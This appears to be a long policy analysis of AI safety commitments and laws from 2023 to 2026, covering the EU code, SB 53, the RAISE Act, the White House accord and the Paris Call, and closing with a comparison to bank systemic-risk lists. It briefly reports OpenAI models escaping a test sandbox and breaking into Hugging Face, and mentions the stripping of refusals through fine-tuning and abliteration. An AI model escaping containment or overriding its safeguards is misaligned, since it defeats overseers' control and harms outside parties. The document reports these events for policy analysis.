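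### Do the commitments suit open developers?

An organisation like EleutherAI could fairly complain that these commitments were written for a different kind of developer. Under the White House text, companies are to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business" and guard them like trade secrets, while EleutherAI develops models to give them away. The safety frameworks that followed Seoul also assume that developers keep their weights private. METR found weight security in eleven of the twelve and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine. When a model crosses a threshold, the usual response is to guard its weights more closely and control how customers use it. An open developer can do neither after publication, so signing would amount to promising to keep some models closed.

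This argument explains why the commitments offer little protection once a model is open, but not who signed them. Meta, IBM and Mistral all publish weights and found the wording acceptable. Reflection and Thinking Machines were too new for either list, while the two non-profits were probably too small or too far from the frontier for governments to think of them. Asking an open developer to promise to keep a dangerous model closed is also not unreasonable, since the promise affects only models above the threshold.

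Open developers' better argument is that outsiders can examine their models. Reflection's mission statement, which Forlini quotes, claims that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their weaknesses and improve their safeguards. Two cases support much of this claim. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish could demonstrate the weakness of Llama 2's safeguards because Meta had published the model. The US government tested DeepSeek's models on its own computers without needing the company's cooperation, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the White House signatories disclosed. For an open model, outsiders can do much of the work that the commitments on testing, flaws and reporting ask of the developer, and they have less reason to present the results favorably.

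They can't decide whether a model is published, though, because their work starts afterward. If they discover that a model is good at planning attacks, attackers already have it. Someone also has to pay for the scrutiny, and a little-known model may get none.

Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and looked for the model's worst-case abilities by retraining it. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company never signed the Seoul text but arranged more outside testing than the text requires.

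The company then judged Inkling mainly by whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that it probably would not. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Comparing a model with existing ones is sensible for a single release but has a serious flaw as a rule for the whole industry, because the baseline rises as developers publish more capable models. Once one developer publishes a model that can break into computer systems, all the others can publish equally capable ones and truthfully report that they have added no material risk. A threshold based on what a model can do, like those in the better Seoul frameworks, stays the same when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model.

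## Lists with a law behind them, 2025 and 2026

Companies also choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out on 10 July 2025. Unlike the White House and Seoul lists, the code is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are and whether or not it signs the code. California and New York have written laws that don't rely on a list of signatories.

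### What signing the code gives a company

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below that line if it is capable enough.

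The code is a ready-made way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright match the first layer of duties, and its chapter on safety and security matches the second. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Other companies must show compliance by "other adequate means", such as an analysis comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the regulator knows less about what they do.

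Suppose two companies guard their model weights equally well, but only one has signed the code. The signatory can show that it applies the code's security measures, while the other company has to describe its own system and argue that it satisfies the Act. Both have to protect the weights, so signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance.

Signing is also far simpler than joining the Seoul list. Any provider, or any company that might become one, can sign by emailing a form, even if it has no model yet. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time.

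The safety chapter calls for a safety framework, as the Seoul text does, but signatories send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also list a report on each model among the documents to submit. Nobody was responsible for asking Mistral why it missed the Seoul deadline, but the AI Office can question Mistral as a signatory to the EU code.

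### Who is on the EU list

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and that Meta refused. By September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, with no explanation for the decrease.

Eight of the 21 are also on the Seoul list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the rest are smaller firms, many of them European, such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Pleias in France. No Chinese developer has signed, although three joined the Seoul list. Reflection, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have not signed either.

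xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one closest to its Seoul promises. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the refusal by arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If he was right, refusing lets Meta do less than the signatories and choose how to document its compliance. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply, but the code could still demand more than the Act requires.

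Meta's refusal mattered much less to the EU than a refusal would have mattered to the organisers in Seoul, because the Act covers every general-purpose model that Meta has put on the EU market since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, including Meta's older models and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's R1.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its powers. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a new laboratory with €20 million in annual revenue could be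 fined three quarters of that.

Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission may then declare binding. The White House and the Seoul organisers had no such way to make companies' promises binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

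The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is hard to tell whether non-signatories got harsher treatment. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published their training-data summaries or had ignored informal inquiries. The stated criterion was therefore contact with the regulator. Signatories probably have more of it, since they sit on a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, but a signatory could still have received a letter if it had little contact, and a non-signatory in close contact could have avoided one. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

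In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, though both are full signatories of the code, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the code's three chapters in some other way.

No fine appears to have followed by late November, when an open letter urged EU leaders to move on from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. Its organisers also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

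### Where the Act falls short

The Act generally exempts tests that companies run before releasing a model. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same reporting describes the breach as a murky area for enforcement, even though OpenAI had signed the EU code and both earlier lists and the Act applied to it. The gap in this case concerned the activity rather than who had signed.

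Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless their models pose systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A Chinese developer that places such a high-risk open model on the EU market therefore has the same duties as an American developer of a comparable closed one.

Most people who modify a model remain outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The $200 retraining that removed Llama 2's refusals used far less than a third of the original compute. A recall order to the original developer would not affect copies already downloaded.

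### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

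A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The whole Alibaba group's revenue would therefore count towards its Qwen team's total, and SpaceX's towards xAI's. The revenue of an investor with a small stake would presumably not count.

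All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports. Because the reports are public, Californians can read them without relying on an official to act on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

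SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law contains nothing like the Seoul promise to stop.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test late in the bill's passage to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. According to a later committee analysis, lawmakers had raised the test to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The state's technology department recommends updates each year, but the legislature would have to enact them, so changing the 10^26 threshold would require a new law.

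As first passed, New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version follows California's definition of a covered model and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

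New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will write and enforce the detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That could let the state adapt some requirements faster than California can.

### Three developers and the California test

The table applies the California test and the EU's systemic-risk test to three imaginary developers. The figures are invented because laboratories seldom publish their training compute. The EU column assumes that each company offers its model in the EU.

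| Developer | Training compute (operations) | Revenue last year | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large company on the earlier lists | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | All duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| New laboratory with $5 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | Basic duties only | Systemic-risk duties |
| Chinese open-weight developer | 6 × 10^25 | $800 million | None | Systemic-risk duties |

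For the large company, SB 53 mostly adds legal force to promises it has already made. If it ignores its own framework, it now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny beside $20 billion in revenue, though a public finding that it broke its safety rules might do more harm.

California's law improves most clearly on the White House and Seoul lists by covering new laboratories. It applies once a laboratory starts a large enough training run, even if the laboratory has released nothing and officials don't know it exists. But the law doesn't require a new laboratory to have a safety framework, and it requires a transparency report only when the laboratory releases a model. A company like Safe Superintelligence might have to publish almost nothing for years.

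If the laboratory's revenue jumped to $900 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in 2028, because the test uses the previous year's figure. New York's original cost test would probably have covered it immediately, since a training run of that size would likely cost more than $100 million. The switch to revenue left out start-ups that have a lot of money but few customers, which spending tests of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would include.

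The law does not cover the Chinese developer, whatever its model can do, because its compute is below 10^26. If it raised its training run to 1.5 × 10^26, all of the law's duties would apply at once. California's definition does not depend on nationality, so the law could in principle cover Zhipu or DeepSeek. Collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the state would be harder, and by then the weights might already be on computers across the world.

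The compute test is the weakest point of these laws. If Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 with fewer than 10^26 operations, California's law treats it like a small chatbot, despite its hacking ability. The EU is better placed because its threshold is ten times lower and it can designate individual models. But its rules apply to a Chinese developer only if the developer puts its model on the European market.

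### Federal law at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed neither a safety law for frontier developers nor a law overriding the states' rules. It failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing such laws. Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the California and New York laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

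Congress came closer to acting in September 2026, the month six companies signed President Trump's voluntary accord. Senate negotiators had a draft that would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

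At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. A single objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a vote. If Warner did that, the objection is weak evidence of how many senators support the bill.

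A federal law could close gaps or open new ones, depending on its threshold. The power to block a model would go further than anything in California or New York. But if Congress set the threshold at 10^27 operations and overrode the state laws, the new laboratory in the table, at 2 × 10^26, would go from basic duties to none.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in Uuk's November newsletter. Trump, who has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

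## The accords of 2026

The AI summit that followed Paris, held in New Delhi in February 2026, added no companies to the Seoul list. Companies made some voluntary promises there, but these appear to have concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, not severe risks. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a French declaration from November, lists the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process among earlier efforts, but nothing from New Delhi.

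Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, and ten signed the Paris Call that autumn. In December a British foundation published a set of safety principles it had developed with several of the same companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump hosted the leaders of the big American AI companies for lunch, and that night he posted the signed text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines far cleverer than people.

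The one-page text has four main parts, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes. Each company should have:

1. Internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models against safety requirements, and can block them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team that runs these controls.
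3. An outside auditor who verifies that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the team, reviews the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These promises are about how a company organises itself. If the team discovers that a new model can help an amateur design a virus, the auditor checks the team's work and the board committee reads the report, but nothing in the four parts sets a level of danger at which the company has to hold the model back. The Seoul text did contain such a promise, and all six companies had already signed it, so the accord brought in no new companies.

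The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny by calling for an auditor. Seoul signatories only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices and that the leading laboratories' safeguards don't always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An auditor who had tried to break that mechanism beforehand might have found the weakness.

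Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day.

### Who wrote it

The accord was apparently Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, adds that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Huang helped win support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting,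 two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The sources are all anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reached the same conclusion.

In 2023 Victor Menaldo complained that established firms could shape voluntary promises to suit themselves. That was partly guesswork, since outsiders did not know who had drafted the White House commitments. In 2026 the head of one of the signatories reportedly wrote the accord. Fourteen months before the accord, Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Meta may have preferred the accord because the auditor's reports go to the company's own board, whereas under the EU code a company sends its safety framework to a regulator.

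### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Neither seems to have publicly given a reason.

Microsoft and Amazon probably don't object to safety promises in general. Both signed the White House commitments in 2023, the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the EU's code in 2025, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks after the lunch. They may have wanted more time, because the draft was at most about a week old and company lawyers tend to want to study something like a new board committee. But Google, Meta and Nvidia also have lawyers and still joined, while Microsoft and Amazon hadn't done so by early December.

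Both also do a lot of business selling other companies' models, so they may not have seen themselves as the developers the accord was for. That doesn't fit well either, because Nvidia signed and is mainly a chip company. I find it most plausible that Microsoft disliked the accord's specific demands on company structure, which the Paris Call mostly lacks, but this is a guess.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but the practical effect is fairly small. The accord still applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic models they offer their customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Microsoft and Amazon have not promised an outside auditor or a board committee for the models they train themselves, although both published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit.

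### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out what the White House published that evening:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
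| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt the company's own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

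These promises are among the easiest to check on any of the lists. In January anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are, and even a refusal to answer will be informative. By comparison, Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators to score companies on the 2023 commitments.

Oddly, though, the auditors arrive a month before the companies need to have any standards to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline to finish, as Stan points out, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

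The bigger weakness is that each company sets its own standards. If one company requires its models to refuse 99% of requests for help with hacking and another requires only 80%, both could pass their audits, even though the second company's model could still help with one request in five. Company representatives are supposed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually fix this, but none of the December dates is for shared standards.

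LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan's description of the pledges as voluntary seems more accurate. They may still carry slightly more legal weight than the 2023 promises, because Kelley Drye's argument about deceptive statements was weakest where the promises were vague or about the distant future. A company that announced in January that it had hired an auditor, when it hadn't, would be making a false statement about the present.

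The December announcement also lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which was already part of SpaceX when it signed in September. In this case, the commitment did remain with the business after a merger.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

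Official versions of the list differ. The one above is the Canadian government's, as reported by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, and it also includes four civil-society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI. Countries may have joined between versions, since the Canadian government said the declaration was open to new signatories and that it would keep updating the list. Someone may also have confused Sakana, a Tokyo company, with the Japanese government, though that would not explain the addition of Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

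Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion over when to do so. The most concrete promise is to have a way of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

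The mention of training and internal use matters because it covers the pre-release testing that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. The Paris Call requires companies to have a way to shut a model down, but doesn't specify when they should use it. The Seoul text describes when a company should stop, without requiring a shutdown mechanism. A company that kept both promises would have a decent policy. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, five of the ten signatories, have made both.

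The Paris Call also deals with open-weight models more directly than the 2023 White House text did. Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards, "including abliteration", a way of suppressing a model's refusals that grew out of work by Arditi and colleagues. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't say how, and the shutdown promise doesn't help with downloaded copies.

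Hugging Face may be the most useful new signatory for this problem. It runs the website that hosts most open models, including altered ones, so it can take down a dangerous model even when the person who altered it has signed nothing, though removing such models is not part of the Paris Call. The other four newcomers are Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators; Synthesia, which makes AI video; and two smaller developers, Domyn in Italy and Sakana. As with the second White House group in 2023, the additions broadened the list but didn't cover much more of the frontier.

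Other parts of the text would help outsiders if the signatories carried them out. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which would make it much easier to score companies. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the effect of this commitment depends on the country.

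### The Dumfries House Principles

In September King Charles III met AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed the ten Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors.

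The Dumfries House Principles on AI have no list of signatories, according to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as having contributed people, along with unnamed "other major technology companies". LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls some of these companies signatories, but the announcement fits Faisal's account better. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said only that the company welcomed the principles.

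Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that some of the principles concern safety: AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and caution at the frontier is common sense. Others cover the environment, fulfilling work, education, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a reference to "potential existential risks".

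It would be very hard to catch a company breaking these principles. They include no test for whether a model is honest by design, and the foundation describes them as values and limits for judging choices, not as a system of regulation. It is also unclear which developers are outside them. Meta isn't among the named companies, but its absence isn't a refusal because there is nothing to sign.

### Companies against lists

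The table compares all four signed lists. Nobody signed the Dumfries principles, so the last column shows whether the Ditchley Foundation named the company as a contributor to the Dumfries talks.

| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul 2024–25 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Dumfries talks 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | named |
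| Google, Nvidia | yes | yes | yes | no | named |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no | not named |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes | named |
| Cohere | yes | yes | no | yes | not named |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no | named |
| IBM, Inflection | yes | yes | no | no | not named |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | no | yes | yes | no | not named |
| Mistral | no | yes | no | yes | not named |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | yes | no | no | no | not named |
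| G42, Magic, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | no | yes | no | no | not named |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | no | yes | no | no | not named |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | no | no | no | yes | not named |
| Reflection, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines | no | no | no | no | not named |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent | no | no | no | no | not named |

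Thirty-one companies have signed at least one of the four lists, but 19 of them have signed only one. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on all four. They also had the two highest scores in both Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Governments have collected the most promises from the companies that already did best on safety by those measures. A first promise from Safe Superintelligence would probably achieve more than a fifth from Anthropic, though promises from Anthropic and OpenAI still have some value because the two companies have some of the most capable models.

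The two 2026 lists together have 14 companies, compared with 20 on the Seoul list. Eleven of the Seoul signatories, including Amazon and all three Chinese companies, signed neither 2026 list. No Chinese laboratory is on the 2023 White House list, the 2026 accord or the Paris Call. That is hardly surprising for the two American lists, but it is more of a loss for the Paris Call, whose text describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". There is no public indication of whether the French invited any Chinese developers.

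Eight notable developers are on none of the lists in the table. Five of them are Chinese, and all of those except Moonshot signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments.

Britain may offer China another way to join an AI accord. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes China, to ratify a global agreement on AI at its summit in Manchester, ABC News reports. Britain takes over the group's presidency next month. The agreement would be between governments, so each would still need a way to bring in its own companies.

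### Are these accords a start?

Defenders of the 2026 texts usually say they are only a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that the White House accord was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Amodei also called it "a start", and James Arroyo, the Ditchley Foundation's director, described the Dumfries principles as "the beginning not the end of the AI story".

The people who signed at the White House disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Amodei wants to slow frontier development, and Huang's company sells the chips that speed it up, so any text both could sign was bound to be modest. Within nine weeks, the companies made the accord more specific by agreeing the December dates. A modest promise that companies keep could be worth more than the Seoul promise to stop, which several signatories have since weakened.

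If the accord's text was kept modest to get the whole industry to sign, that didn't work. The accord has six signatories, while the much more demanding Seoul text had sixteen on its first day. Two of the companies whose leaders were in the room didn't sign.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call is too weak. It has no deadlines, and Stanciuc notes that it has no shared risk limits. If OpenAI and Mistral each found that its new model could plan an attack on a power grid, one could withhold its model while the other published the weights, and it would be hard to show that either had broken the declaration. Basu summed up the White House accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

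A more serious worry is that such accords could replace legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented the September accord as settling the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations", according to Basu, and the accord can't have caused the Senate's talks on an AI bill to stall, because they had already stalled by the day of the lunch. Pressure for a law has continued since. On 4 December Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, published a letter asking Congress to legislate immediately and create a separate AI regulator.

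If the accords are a start, they should be gaining signatories. The Paris Call is open to new ones, but the White House doesn't appear to have published a way to join its accord. The December deadlines applied to the same six companies that signed in September.

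## How financial regulators named systemically important firms, 1984 to 2026

The first well-known list of financial firms too important to fail came partly from the press. In May 1984 large depositors pulled billions of dollars out of Continental Illinois, one of the ten biggest banks in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally guaranteed deposits only up to $100,000, promised to cover all of the bank's depositors and general creditors. That September Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks, told a congressional committee that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. The Wall Street Journal reported the policy, and the press supplied the names of eleven banks.

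The named banks took on no obligations in return. A depositor with $5 million in one of them no longer had to worry about the bank's health, as they still would at the twelfth-largest bank. When small banks failed in the 1980s, officials did not always protect deposits above the insurance limit.

### What the 1984 list was worth

O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, measured how Conover's announcement affected bank shareholders. They used an event study, which separates the effect of news from ordinary market movements. If a bank's shares usually move in line with the market but rise 2% on the day of the news while the market rises 0.5%, the other 1.5 percentage points count as the effect of the news. Averaging across banks removes much of the noise from events at individual banks.

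The banks covered by the promise gained, while the others lost even though nothing had been taken from them. The effect varied with a bank's solvency and size, which makes sense because a guarantee is worth most to a bank that might need it. Investors may have concluded that the government would let the excluded banks fail, or that those banks would now have to pay more than their protected rivals to attract large deposits.

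O'Hara and Shaw also found that the market reacted to the policy as the Wall Street Journal described it, not as the Comptroller intended it. This makes it less likely that share prices were responding to something else. A newspaper's account of a list therefore shifted market value between banks before any regulator had written one down.

A bank could get into the protected group by growing. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) found that during the merger boom of 1991 to 2004, banks paid more for mergers that took them past the sizes commonly considered too big to fail. It estimated the extra payments at $15 billion or more. Congress had tried to limit the policy in 1991 by telling the FDIC to deal with failed banks in the cheapest way, with an exception for failures that threatened the whole system.

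### The Financial Stability Board's list

The 2008 financial crisis reversed the purpose of such lists. Governments had rescued one large firm after another, and now wanted such firms to be less likely to fail and easier to close. In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board named its first 29 global systemically important banks.

The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) describes four requirements for the banks it names. A listed bank must hold extra capital and enough debt of a kind that regulators can wipe out or convert into shares if it fails. It must also help plan its own orderly closure and meet higher supervisory expectations for its risk management. The Board cannot impose these requirements itself, so national authorities apply them to their own banks.

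A bank cannot apply to join the list, but it can leave by shrinking or simplifying its business. It can also leave by growing more slowly than its competitors, because the selection method compares banks with one another.

### How a bank gets its score

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, designed the method. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a large, cautious bank scores higher than a reckless one of moderate size.

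The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five equally weighted categories for scoring banks: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, complexity, and substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to replace the bank's services. The Committee measures these with 13 indicators, each calculated as the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size. The overall score is the average of the five categories, rounded to a whole number, and a bank needs at least 130 to be on the list.

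HSBC's figures for the end of 2024 show how this works. HSBC's *G-SIB Indicators Disclosure* (2025) reports total exposures of $3,135 billion, or about €3,017 billion at the official exchange rate. The sample's total, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, was €112,282 billion. HSBC's share is 2.69%, so it gets 269 points for size. The same division for the other indicators gives these results:

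| Category | Points for each indicator | Category score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures 269 | 269 |
| Connections | Claims on financial firms 286, debts to them 272, securities issued 211 | 256 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients 364, payments 328, underwriting 222, trading volume 65 | 279 |
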